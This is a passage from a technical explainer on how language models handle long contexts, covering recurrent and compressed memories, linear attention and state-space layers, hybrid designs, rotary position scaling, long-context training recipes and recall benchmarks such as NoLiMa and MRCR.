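Transformer-XL therefore leaves positions out of the stored states and brings in the distance between two tokens when it computes their attention score:

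score(i, j) = q_i · k_j + q_i · r(i−j) + u · k_j + v · r(i−j)

The first term compares the content of the two tokens, as in ordinary attention. The vector r(i−j) depends only on how far apart they are, so the second term can raise the scores of particular distances for a particular query. The learned vectors u and v, which are the same for every query, raise the scores of some content and some distances. Two tokens five places apart get the same r(5) wherever the segment border falls, so the old states stay usable. Most current models use rotary positions, which also make scores depend on distance.

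### How far the recurrence reaches

A state in layer n draws on stored states from layer n−1, which drew on layer n−2 in the segment before. Each layer therefore extends the reach by one memory length, as *LaMemo* (2022) also explains:

reach ≈ number of layers × stored states per layer

With 12 layers and 512 stored states, that makes 6,144 tokens, although each query attends directly only to those 512 states and its own segment.

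As with sliding-window attention, an exact detail from that far back may be lost as it moves up through the layers. A number from 3,000 tokens ago would have to pass through about six layers. The early steps also happen before anyone has asked about the number, so nothing in the text yet marks it as important.

The stop-gradient makes such losses more likely. Gradients from errors in a later segment cannot flow back through the stored states of an earlier one, so training cannot directly teach the early layers to pass on information useful for later segments. *LaMemo* updates stored states with information from newer tokens to reduce this problem.

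Dai and colleagues measured the context length beyond which extra text stopped improving predictions by a set margin. For their 151-million-parameter model, that length was 900 words on the hardest tenth of the examples and 700 on all of them. The base model has 16 layers, according to NVIDIA, which published its own version of the code, and it predicted best with an attention length of 640. Multiplying the two gives a theoretical reach of about 10,000 words, more than ten times the measured figure. Part of the gap may arise because the test used Wikipedia articles averaging 3,600 words, in which few words depend on something thousands of words earlier.

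In 2019, Transformer-XL had an effective length of 900 words, 80% longer than the 500 of the best recurrent network in the comparison. A smaller version reached 700 words, 450% longer than an ordinary transformer's 128, but managed only 300 without recurrence. Transformer-XL also lowered the record perplexity on the Wikipedia test from 20.5 to 18.3. Recurrence helped even on a collection of shuffled sentences, where it lowered perplexity from 27.1 to 25.2. Shuffled sentences contain no long-range information, so that gain must come from giving the first words of each segment some context.

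Transformer-XL was also up to 1,874 times faster in tests than an earlier transformer, which had to reread a whole segment for every prediction. Current models avoid this rereading by using a cache, so the figure is a poor measure of the method's advantage today.

### Compressing and rewriting the past

Transformer-XL discards its oldest states when its store is full. *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (Rae, Potapenko and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that compresses them instead. Each layer has one queue of recent states and a second queue of compressed ones. When states leave the first queue, a small network merges every c of them into one and adds the result to the second. The oldest compressed states eventually drop out. The model attends to both queues in the same way.

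The reach becomes the number of layers times (recent states + c × compressed states). With 12 layers, 256 states of each kind and c = 3, the reach is 12,288 tokens, twice Transformer-XL's for the same number of comparisons. Rae and colleagues tested both designs with 36-layer models on books published before 1919, and compression lowered perplexity from 36.3 to 33.6.

"Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling" also compares ways of training the network that does the compressing. One version learned to preserve enough to rebuild the original states, while another only had to preserve what attention was reading from them. The second did slightly better on Wikipedia text, at 0.973 bits per character against 0.984 (lower is better). When space is limited, dropping what the model is not using seems to help. However, a later question may ask about a detail that was dropped because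 it had not yet been useful.

The Recurrent Memory Transformer stores much less. Bulatov and colleagues introduced it in *Recurrent Memory Transformer* (2022), building on the memory tokens that Burtsev and colleagues proposed in 2020. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) describes these tokens as a learned scratchpad, made of extra vectors at the start of the text that every other token can attend to. The recurrent version puts one group of m memory tokens before each segment and another after it. The segment's tokens read from the first group. The second group collects information from the segment and the old memory, and its final-layer outputs become the first group of the next segment.

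The model rewrites its whole memory after every segment, so a fact survives only if the model copies it each time. A fact can cross any number of segments, because the top layer's output becomes input to the bottom layer for the next segment. The survey *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024) contrasts this with Transformer-XL, whose reach depends on its number of layers. Bulatov's group also passed training errors back through the memory to earlier segments, so the model can learn what to save.

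In 2023 the same group reported that a model of this kind could carry facts across two million tokens of unrelated text. But the model had learned in training which kind of fact it would need, whereas a general assistant has to keep whatever its user might ask about.

### Linear attention and state-space layers

Linear attention replaces the growing list of keys and values with one matrix per head. Ordinary attention cannot do this because softmax needs a separate score for each query and key. If the dot product itself serves as the weight, the order of the calculation can change. Adding up (q · k_j) v_j over all earlier tokens gives the same result as adding up the matrices v_j k_jᵀ first and multiplying the total by q. The model can build that total as it reads:

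write: S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

read: o_t = S_t q_t

The matrix S stays the same size, so a token at position one million takes no more work than one at position ten. (The 2020 version of linear attention also applied a function to queries and keys to keep the weights positive, and divided by their total.)

For example, suppose keys have two numbers and values have one, so that S is a pair of numbers. A text gives the rent as 4, with key (1, 0), and the deposit as 7, with key (0, 1). S becomes (4, 7), and a query of (1, 0) correctly returns 4. If the text then corrects the rent to 5, simple addition changes S to (9, 7). S is still only two numbers, but the same query now returns 9 instead of 5.

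The delta rule fixes this by first reading what S holds for the key and then writing only the difference:

S_t = S_(t−1) + β_t (v_t − S_(t−1) k_t) k_tᵀ

Here β_t, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the difference to write. With β_t = 1, the correction changes S from (4, 7) to (5, 7), as it should.

Suppose instead that S is still (4, 7) and the text mentions a third item, a fee of 2. Two-number keys have only two independent directions, so the third key has to overlap with the others. If that key is (0.6, 0.8), S returns 8 for it instead of 2, so the delta rule subtracts 6 times the key from S and leaves (0.4, 2.2). S now returns the correct value of 2 for the fee, but it returns 0.4 for the rent and 2.2 for the deposit. For the same reason, a head with 128-number keys can hold at most 128 unrelated values exactly.

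Most later designs differ in how they make room for new information. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) traces the development from RetNet to Gated DeltaNet, and *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) added Kimi Delta Attention. All the layers below read the matrix by multiplying it by a query.

| Layer | What it writes | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
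| Linear attention | The new value under its key | Nothing |
| RetNet | The same | A fixed share of the whole matrix at each token |
| Gated linear attention | The same | A share that depends on the current token |
| DeltaNet | The difference between the new value and the stored one | The old value under that key |
| Gated DeltaNet | The same difference | The old value, plus a share of the whole matrix that depends on the token |
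| Kimi Delta Attention | The same difference | The same, with a separate share for each of the key's numbers |

State-space layers such as Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, come from the mathematics of control systems but work in a similar way:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

The state h_t is the memory. A_t determines how much of the old state stays, B_t what the new input x_t adds, and C_t what the layer reads out. Mamba computes all three from the current token, so it can ignore filler words and keep a name in its state.

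### Memories that learn during use

Infini-attention, which Google researchers introduced in 2024, combines ordinary attention with a linear-attention matrix. Each head attends normally within the current segment, then writes the segment's keys and values into its matrix, either by addition or by a form of the delta rule. Queries in later segments read both their own segment and the matrix, and a learned gate mixes the two results.

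The Google team reported that a model with one billion weights could find a number hidden in a million tokens after training on inputs of 5,000 tokens. Engineers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, tried to reproduce the method that summer and found that results got worse the more often the model compressed its memory. The two findings are compatible because a matrix can easily store a single number from repetitive filler, while real documents contain far more that might matter.

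The delta rule can also be understood as a form of learning. Suppose S is a tiny model that predicts the value v from the key k, with an error of ½‖Sk − v‖². Training reduces a model's error in small steps, and one such step of size β is exactly the delta rule. Yu Sun and colleagues developed this idea in 2024 under the name test-time training. In their design, the state is the weights of a small network inside the layer, and the layer updates those weights as it processes the text. It reads from this memory by running the network on a query and writes to it by changing the weights, which also disturbs what they held before.

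Google's Titans, from the end of 2024, also adjusts a small network as it reads. The size of the adjustment depends on how badly the network predicted the new value, so unexpected material changes the network more. Part of each adjustment carries over to the following tokens, and a learned forgetting rate shrinks the old weights. A model's weights usually stay fixed during use, but the weights in such layers change, though the changes normally last only for one session.

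A 2025 version of test-time training by Arnuv Tandon and colleagues shows that average prediction quality can be misleading. Their model used sliding-window attention and updated some of its feed-forward layers as it read. Its predictions improved with longer context as much as a full-attention model's did, up to 128,000 tokens, but the full-attention model was much better at finding a planted detail. The updated weights evidently captured much more about the text's subject and style than about its exact content.

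### What a fixed-size state cannot hold

A memory of B bits can distinguish at most 2^B different texts, so it cannot reproduce every possible text longer than B bits. This limit is very high. If every query head in the Llama-shaped model of the previous section kept a 128 × 128 matrix, the state would take up 168 megabytes over 80 layers, as much as 512 tokens of the model's ordinary cache. At 17 bits per token, 168 megabytes could in principle encode nearly 80 million tokens.

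Real models fall far short of this because they have to record each token as it arrives, usually before the question appears, and because the items stored in the matrix can interfere with one another.

Samy Jelassi and colleagues tested this in *Repeat After Me* (2024). They proved that a two-layer transformer can copy strings whose length grows exponentially with its size, while a model with a fixed-size state is subject to the limit above. In their experiments, Mamba needed far more training examples than a transformer to learn to copy random strings. They also gave existing models a phone book and asked for one person's number. When the book was long enough, a transformer with 410 million weights did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion.

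Simran Arora and colleagues had found a similar weakness in gated convolutions, another substitute for attention. In *Zoology* (2023), they traced 82% of the gap in prediction quality between these models and transformers to cases where the model had to repeat something from earlier in the text. In a later study, they found that recall improved as the state got larger, but a larger state takes more memory, which gives up some of the saving.

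Small errors in a memory can ruin exact recall, even when each token has its own entry. In *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, Rasymas (2026) converted one model's stored memory into another's format. In texts of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, recall of a planted detail rose from 9% to 99% when the method also recovered which token each entry stood for.

### Why hybrid models keep some full attention

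A hybrid model uses fixed-size memories in most of its layers and full attention in the rest. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* attributes this arrangement to the limited recall of fixed-size memories. The full-attention layers keep a separate entry for every token, so the model can still look up an exact word or number, while the other layers use a constant amount of computation per token.

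Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear has one layer of full attention for every three layers of Kimi Delta Attention, and the full-attention layers use DeepSeek's compact latent format for their cache. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has the same proportion, with Gated DeltaNet as the linear layer. In the Llama-shaped model, replacing three layers in four would reduce the cache at a million tokens from 328 GB to about 82 GB. aicatnews' *Kimi Linear* reports a 75% saving for Moonshot AI's model, which follows from the same arithmetic, and up to six times the writing speed at a million tokens. The remaining full-attention layers still have a growing cache and quadratic computation, so a hybrid needs less memory and computation for a long context, but both eventually grow in the same way as with full attention.

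Besides saving money, the linear layers seem to help build the query that a full-attention layer then uses to look something up. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found this in hybrids with Gated DeltaNet and with Mamba-2. It may help explain why a few full-attention layers are enough.

In 2024, Nvidia researchers provided some of the best evidence for hybrids by training models with eight billion weights on the same data. The pure Mamba models matched the transformer on many tests but did worse at copying and at looking up phone numbers. A hybrid with attention in 7% of its layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average. Zhang and colleagues report that Kimi Linear, another hybrid, outperformed full attention on short and long texts in matched comparisons.

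Kimi Linear's results come from its developer. Another developer, the Chinese company MiniMax, built its MiniMax-01 model as a hybrid in early 2025 but went back to full attention for M2 that October. It said that the hybrid had looked just as good on standard tests, but that weaknesses in multi-step reasoning appeared at larger scale.

Several open models of 2026 are nevertheless hybrids. The largest is Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights according to its developer, Moonshot AI. *Kimi K3* (arxiviq) describes the same three-to-one pattern as in Kimi Linear and a window of a million tokens. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* (codepointer) explains that each head in the linear layers keeps a single 128 × 128 matrix. Moonshot AI built its flagship this way, which suggests that it trusts the earlier comparisons but doesn't prove that nothing is lost.

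Other developers have made similar choices. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B combine Gated DeltaNet with full attention. Judging by *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* (李娜, 2026), 34 of the 45 layers (again about three in four) in GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, appear to use Kimi's linear attention. Kahawatungu's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* describes a smaller model for agents, released in August, that mixes Mamba-2 layers with a few attention layers and accepts up to a million tokens.

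Compressed and sparse attention, like fixed-size states, can reduce the memory or computation that most layers need. DeepSeek-V4 uses both kinds of attention, and Xiaomi has chosen a related design for its coming MiMo-V3, in which a few full-attention layers find the important tokens and the sparse layers after them reuse the selection. Xiaomi estimates that this shrinks the cache for a million tokens to 2.7 GB, from 12 GB with its earlier mix of full and sliding-window attention, according to IT之家's *小米公开 MiMo-V3 核心架构 HySparse2*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the designs of their leading models, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models contain fixed-size memories.

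## How models are trained to handle longer positions

A model trained only on texts of up to 4,096 tokens usually fails on longer ones, even when the hardware has room for a much larger cache. The attention formula works for any number of tokens, but attention scores depend partly on how far apart two tokens are, and the model was not trained on larger distances. Developers therefore change how the model encodes position and then train it further on long texts.

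A model needs some encoding of position because a dot product ignores word order. Without one, the first layer would compare a query with the same keys in "the dog bit the man" as in "the man bit the dog".

### Rotary position embedding

*Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes rotary position embedding as the most common method. In *RoFormer* (2021), Su, Lu and colleagues started from the requirement that the score between a query at position m and a key at position n depend on position only through the distance m − n. For vectors of two numbers, they met this requirement by rotating each vector by an angle proportional to its position. A step of one token must have the same effect everywhere in the text, so the angle grows by a constant θ per token.

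A turn leaves a vector's length unchanged, and a dot product depends only on the two lengths and the angle between the vectors. If R(a) stands for a turn through angle a, then

(R(mθ) q) · (R(nθ) k) = |q| |k| cos((m − n)θ + α)

where α is the angle between q and k before the turn. Suppose that θ is 30° and that q and k are both (1, 0). At positions 5 and 3, the vectors point to 150° and 90°, and their dot product is cos 60° = 0.5. At positions 105 and 103 it is also 0.5.

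A head with 128 numbers has 64 such pairs, and its score is the sum of their 64 dot products. Each pair turns at its own speed:

θ_i = b^(−2i/128), for i = 0 to 63

tokens per full turn = 2π × b^(2i/128)

The number b is the base, which Su and colleagues set to 10,000. The fastest pair turns 57° per token and completes a turn in about six tokens, while the slowest takes about 54,000. Fast pairs distinguish neighbouring tokens, and slow pairs distinguish near from far. The model turns only queries and keys, and the method adds no weights. (The turn differs at every position, so no single fixed matrix can absorb it, which is why DeepSeek's latent attention stores position separately.)

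### Why unseen distances break a model

In training on 4,096-token texts, the slowest-rotating pair of dimensions turns by at most 27°. At a distance of 20,000 tokens it would turn by 132°. If the query and key point the same way in that pair before rotation, the cosine of the angle between them never falls below 0.89 in training, but at 132° it is −0.67, so a match that always raised the attention score in training would lower it.

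With a base of 10,000, 18 of the 64 pairs do not complete a full turn within 4,096 tokens, so longer texts produce angles that are new to the model. The other pairs have already passed through every angle. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) bases its method on this difference.

In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) tested Meta's LLaMA 7B beyond the 2,048 tokens it was built for. The model's perplexity on books rose from 7.2 at that length to above 1,000 at 4,096. Such a model can't answer a question at position 3,000 even if the answer is at position 2,900, because the distant tokens are still included in the softmax and a few very high scores can take nearly all the weight. Chen and colleagues showed that a sum of cosines can stay between −1 and 1 over the trained range and exceed 8,000 outside it.

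Training on longer texts without changing the encoding helped very little. After 10,000 steps on texts of 8,192 tokens, the model's effective context length had risen only from 2,048 to 2,560. This was by a lenient standard, which required the model to recover a planted number in at least a fifth of attempts.

### Changing the encoding

ALiBi (attention with linear biases) does not use rotation, so it avoids the problem of unfamiliar angles. The method, described in *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021), subtracts a penalty from each attention score equal to the distance between the two tokens times a fixed slope. With eight heads, the slopes range from 1/2 to 1/256. Even at the smallest slope, the score of a token 1,000 positions back drops by 3.9, which cuts its weight relative to the current token to 2% of what it would be without the penalty. At 20,000 positions the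 penalty is 78, and the token has practically no influence.

ALiBi keeps the model stable by making it largely ignore distant text. In the largest test by Press and colleagues, models predicted text best when inputs were about twice as long as those used in training. Most of the improvement came from giving the first words of each segment more context, and little came from using a longer history. Transformer-XL improved on shuffled sentences for the same reason.

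Position interpolation keeps the rotation and compresses the positions. To stretch a window from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, the software divides every position by eight, so position 20,000 becomes 2,500. This keeps all distances within the range seen in training. Chen and colleagues extended the context windows of LLaMA models to up to 32,768 tokens with about 1,000 training steps.

This stretching makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. After an eightfold stretch, the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions turns only 7° from one token to the next. When Chen and colleagues extended LLaMA 7B's context window to 8,192 tokens, its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, fell from 76.1% to 73.2%. At 32,768 tokens, it fell to 64.7%. They suggest that BoolQ depends on close attention to word order.

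Raising the base doesn't change the speed of the fastest pair, but it slows the others, with the slowest pairs affected most. With a base of 500,000, as in Llama 3, the slowest pair takes about 2.6 million tokens to complete a turn. This doesn't give the model a usable window of that length, because that pair completes only 0.3% of a turn over the 8,192 tokens of the model's original window. Changing the base of a finished model also disturbs what it has learned. In *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024) changed the base of Llama-3-8B without retraining it, and its score on school maths problems fell from 44.7 to 40.1.

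YaRN slows each pair according to how many turns it completes within the original window. Pairs that complete more than 32 turns keep their speed, pairs that complete less than one slow down by the full stretch factor, and those in between slow down by a smaller factor. The table shows how much each method slows four of the 64 pairs in a model with a base of 10,000 and an original window of 4,096 tokens. Interpolation and YaRN are set for an eightfold stretch.

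| Pair | Original tokens per turn | Interpolation | Base of 83,000 | Base of 500,000 | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 | 8× | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 33rd | 628 | 8× | 2.9× | 7.1× | 3.6× |
| 51st | 8,379 | 8× | 5.2× | 21× | 8× |
| 64th | 54,410 | 8× | 8× | 47× | 8× |

A base of 83,000 slows the last pair by the required eightfold, but slows the 51st pair too little. The 51st pair completed 49% of a turn in training and would reach 75% at 32,768 tokens. A base of 500,000 keeps the 51st pair within the angles seen in training, but slows the last pair far more than necessary, so the last pair's angle barely changes with distance. Peng and colleagues note that developers usually have to find the best base by trial and error.

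With YaRN, different pairs of dimensions encode the same gap as different distances. In an eightfold stretch, a gap of 20,000 tokens still counts as 20,000 for the fastest-rotating pairs but as 2,500 for the slowest. YaRN also multiplies all attention scores by a constant, about 1.46 for this stretch, which concentrates attention on the best matches. If the settings are fixed, these changes affect short prompts too. Software can instead increase the stretch as the text grows, but this changes every key's rotation, so the cache has to store unrotated keys.

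LongRoPE (2024), from Microsoft researchers, tries many combinations of stretching factors, with a separate factor for each pair of dimensions, and keeps those with the lowest perplexity. It also leaves the first tokens of the text unstretched. The researchers trained a model at up to 256,000 tokens, stretched it again to about two million, and then searched for other factors to repair its performance on short texts, because no single set works well at all lengths. AdaRoPE (2026) gives each attention head its own rotation speeds and scaling. Tuning only these settings on as few as 100 samples gave better long-context results than YaRN when extending two small models from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens.

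### Layers without positional encoding

Some designs drop positional encoding in part of the model. In Meta's Llama 4 Scout, three of every four layers use rotation and attend only within blocks of 8,192 tokens, so the distances they encode never exceed that length. Every fourth layer attends to the whole text and has no positional encoding. These layers can match content at any distance, but when two distant passages match equally well, the only information about which came later is in traces of order that other layers have left in the vectors. Kimi Linear similarly has no positional encoding in its full-attention layers and relies on its linear layers to supply the order.

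A model without position encoding still has a length limit. The causal mask gives every token a different number of predecessors, and a model can learn to infer position from that. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) found such position signals in models with no encoding. Beyond the trained length, the signals took on values that had not occurred in training, and the attention pattern collapsed. Meta trained Scout on texts of up to 256,000 tokens, and its claimed ten-million-token window is about forty times that length.

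### The long-context stage

Developers usually do most of the training on short sequences and extend the window near the end, because long sequences take more computation per token. Gao and colleagues trained their model, ProLong, on 20 billion tokens in sequences of 64,000 tokens, then on another 20 billion in sequences of up to 512,000. The first stage took 2,200 hours of H100 processor time and the second took 12,200.

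In 2025, Alibaba's report on Qwen3 described raising the base from 10,000 to a million for a final stage at 32,768 tokens, with YaRN and a further technique to extend the window fourfold in use. Reports from 2026 describe similar methods:

- SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the same change of base, at the start of a stage with about 220 billion tokens at a length of 32,000. A stage at 128,000 follows. The data include long chains of reasoning and whole code repositories, chosen with agents in mind. In the developer's experiments, the new base led to better retrieval than interpolation alone.
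- AMD's *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) combines a base of eight million with YaRN to go from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. Mathematics, coding and reasoning can get worse in the process, so a second stage rebalances the data to recover them.
- *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on a family of open models, describes four steps from 8,192 to 262,144 tokens. Most of the training text at each step comes from the mixture used at the end of ordinary training. The rest is long documents and artificial tasks with checkable answers.

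As with their models' designs, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no comparable detail.

### What the ProLong experiments found

To test how the choice of training text matters, Gao and colleagues continued training Llama-3-8B on 5 billion tokens with a context length of 64,000 tokens, changing one part of the mixture at a time. They then gave each version the same instruction-following training and tested it at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens on six kinds of task from HELMET, a collection of long-context tests. In the comparison below, long texts made up 60% of the data and the same mix of short texts made up the rest.

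| Source of the long texts | Exact recall | Learning from examples | Average of six kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 84.1 | 67.5 | 50.9 |
| Scientific papers | 90.3 | 68.0 | 51.4 |
| Code repositories | 99.2 | 61.2 | 52.3 |
| Books | 94.9 | 72.2 | 53.8 |
| Books and repositories equally | 96.0 | 73.9 | 54.6 |

A mixture with 60% long text gave the best average. With only long text, perplexity on books kept improving, but performance on the long-context tasks got much worse. Replacing the chosen mix of short texts with other collections lowered the long-context average from 54.6 to between 52.0 and 53.0.

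Training at lengths beyond the test length also helped. After 4 billion more tokens of training at lengths up to 512,000 tokens, the model scored 98.5 on exact recall at 64,000 tokens, compared with 95.0 after the same amount of training at 64,000. Gao and colleagues suggest that longer documents give the model more practice at each distance between tokens. In eight documents of 65,536 tokens, only the first and last tokens of each document are 65,535 positions apart, which gives eight pairs at that distance. One document eight times as long contains about 459,000 such pairs.

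All these experiments used a single model with 8 billion weights, and the best mixes differ by about a point, so the exact proportions may not carry over to other models. But the general recipe was still in use in 2026, when *Shuffle the Context* used ProLong's data and, for its Llama model, the same base of eight million.

### Why a wide window can remain poorly used

Most words in a long document are predictable from the preceding few sentences, so ordinary training does little to teach a model to use earlier text. If 50 of the 100,000 tokens in a novel depend on something from many chapters earlier, raising the model's probability for each of them from 10% to 90% lowers the average loss by only 0.0011 and perplexity by about 0.1%. A developer watching the average would hardly notice whether the model had learned to use the earlier chapters.

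In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) found that differences in training loss during the long-context stage accounted for only 6% of the variation in HELMET scores across 26 models.

Long documents are also scarce. *SpectralShift* (2026) mainly used a length of 64,000 tokens because an open collection of long documents had too few beyond 128,000. Developers can fill a long sequence by joining short documents, but unrelated documents give the model nothing useful to connect. Many developers therefore block attention between them, and Gao and colleagues found that this improved results on both short and long tasks.

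Choosing documents whose parts are closely connected makes better use of existing training data. *Long Context is Not Long at All* (2024) scores each document by how much its earlier parts help a small model predict the later ones. Llama 2 models trained on the best-scoring half did better on long-context tests than models trained on a random half.

Developers can also create the missing connections by inserting questions and answers into long documents, as they did for Apertus 1.5, so that the model practises finding a passage far from the question. But when Gao and colleagues used artificial long examples for half of ProLong's instruction data, its average score fell from 55.7 to 43.3. They suspect that such examples help mainly when a model has had too little long-context training before.

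Reinforcement learning rewards the model for correctly answering a question about a long input, so a model that misses the relevant passage can lose the whole reward. This training takes a lot of computation because the model must read the input and write out its reasoning on each attempt. Alibaba's QwenLong-L1 (2025) therefore started with inputs of up to 20,000 tokens and moved on to 60,000. LoongRL, from Microsoft researchers later that year, hid the real question behind a chain of clues scattered among irrelevant documents. The researchers report that training on inputs of about 16,000 tokens improved results at 128,000, so the model may be partly learning a way of searching that works at any length. Some developers also train agents to continue from summaries of their own work.

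In *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, Wang, Min and Zou (2026) attribute a sharp fall in Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at about half its context window partly to short training texts, but they did not vary the training data to test this. They also attribute the fall partly to rotary positions repeating after about 63,000 tokens. That figure assumes a rotary base of 10,000, but the model's published settings use 1,000,000. Even if one pair of dimensions completed a full turn, that wouldn't make the other 63 pairs repeat.

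Better data cannot fully make up for an unsuitable model design. Bertsch and colleagues trained their 26 models, each with about 7 billion weights, on the same 140 billion tokens and then on 10 billion more in sequences of 64,000 tokens. The models differed mainly in whether they shared key and value heads, used sliding windows in most layers, normalised their queries and keys, or began training with sequences of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192. HELMET scores at 32,000 tokens ranged from 29.9 to 56.4, and the low scores came from combinations of these choices. Sliding windows alone lowered scores by about one point, but they lowered scores by an average of nine points in models that also shared key and value heads. The worst design scored lower after 50 billion tokens of long-context training than the Llama 3 design did after one billion. Tests on short texts before long-context training poorly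 predicted these differences.

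## How well models find and combine information in long inputs

A model's effective context length is the longest input at which it still does a given task to a stated standard. It depends on the task and the standard as well as the model. RULER, the set of 13 artificial tasks mentioned earlier, uses a fixed standard of 85.6%, the score of Meta's Llama 2 7B at 4,000 tokens. NoLiMa, a test from 2025, uses 85% of the model's own score on short texts.

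The two standards can give different effective lengths for the same results. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next correctly answered 93.9% of questions about a set of documents at 32,000 tokens, 87.9% at 128,000 and 82.7% at 200,000. Its effective length is between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens by the fixed standard, but at least 200,000 by the relative one, because its score at 200,000 is still 88% of its score at 32,000. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of published results, cites a rule of thumb that models can use 60–70% of their advertised window, but no single percentage can hold for every task.

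### One planted fact

The simplest test is the needle in a haystack, which the programmer Greg Kamradt popularised in November 2023. He placed a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park inside a long collection of essays on other subjects, then asked the model for the best thing to do in San Francisco. He repeated this with many input lengths and positions for the sentence. GPT-4 Turbo began to miss the sentence at about 73,000 tokens, well below its limit of 128,000.

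Claude 2.1 did much worse, but Anthropic raised its score from 27% to 98% by starting the model's answer with a phrase about the most relevant sentence in the context. Evidently, the model could find the sentence but tended not to base an answer on something so out of place. By early 2024, Google was reporting recall above 99% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at up to a million tokens.

The test resembles some real work, such as finding an account number in a file or, for a safety classifier, finding one explicit request in a long transcript. But the planted sentence repeats words from the question and is unrelated to the text around it, so a model can find it by matching words.

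### A fact that shares no words with the question

NoLiMa, by Ali Modarressi and colleagues, removes matching keywords from the question and the planted sentence. In one item, the planted sentence is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To find the sentence, the model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden.

Every model in the test accepted at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, 10 of the 12 models in the first version of the study scored less than half of what they scored on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%, and its effective length was 8,000 tokens. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The same models did well on ordinary needle tests at the same lengths, so the comparison between the two kinds of test is still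 informative.

### Several near-identical items

In MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), the input contains several items that fit the request equally well. OpenAI's version, based on an idea from Google researchers, uses a long artificial conversation in which a user asks for many short pieces of writing, such as a poem about frogs or a blog post about tapirs. The user makes an identical request for a poem about tapirs eight times and receives eight different poems. In the final message, the user asks the model to reproduce one of these poems, such as the sixth, word for word, with a given code in front.

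To do this, the model must find the eight tapir poems, ignore the blog post about tapirs and the poem about frogs, and copy the right poem. A query for "poem about tapirs" matches all eight about equally, so the model must also track their order to pick out the sixth. A program then scores the answer from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the correct poem. A model that found all eight poems and picked one at random would average a little over 0.125, because a wrong poem still earns a small amount for chance resemblance.

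The table shows scores on version 2 of the test with eight planted items and inputs close to a million tokens long. Most come from the developers, in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* and Anthropic's announcement that its million-token window was generally available.

| Model | Score | Length | Reasoning setting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
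| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5% | 1M | Not stated | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.3% | 1M | Not stated | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 1M | Not stated | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 1M | Maximum | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% | 512K–1M | Extra high | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% | 512K–1M | Not stated | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% | 512K–1M | Extra high | OpenAI |
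| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% | 512K–1M | Best of all settings | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 55.5% | 512K–1M | Extra high | Meta |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 512K–1M | Best of all settings | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 98.1% | 512K–1M | Maximum | Meta |

The two scores for Opus 4.6 probably reflect two reasoning settings. The survey's 76.0% comes from an Anthropic document that reports results at the maximum setting, including 93.0% at 256,000 tokens. The technology site allthings.how, which summarised the Opus 4.7 system card, gives 78.3%, along with 91.9% at 256,000 tokens. Anthropic's "1M" probably means the same range as OpenAI's "512K–1M", because OpenAI lists Anthropic's 32.2% for Opus 4.7 under its 512K–1M heading. Meta does not state which version of MRCR it used, but its scores for GPT-5.6 Sol are identical to OpenAI's for version 2 with eight items.

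Small differences in the table mean little. GPT-5.2 has published scores of 63.9%, 70.0% and 77.0% at about 256,000 tokens. *Long Context Benchmarks* attributes the spread mainly to differences in reasoning effort and in how testers averaged over lengths. Chance alone can also move a score by several points, because OpenAI's public data set has only 100 items for each range of lengths. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 83.1% at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens but 87.5% at twice that length. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Muse Spark 1.3 is well within this margin.

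The rise from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra is far too large to be noise, but it is less clear how much of it carries over to other tasks. Muse Spark improved by 43 points between versions 1.2 and 1.3, and Meta does not explain why. Part of the gain may come from the higher reasoning setting. Developers can also generate as many practice items of this kind as they want, so training on similar tasks could raise the score this much without an equal gain on ordinary documents.

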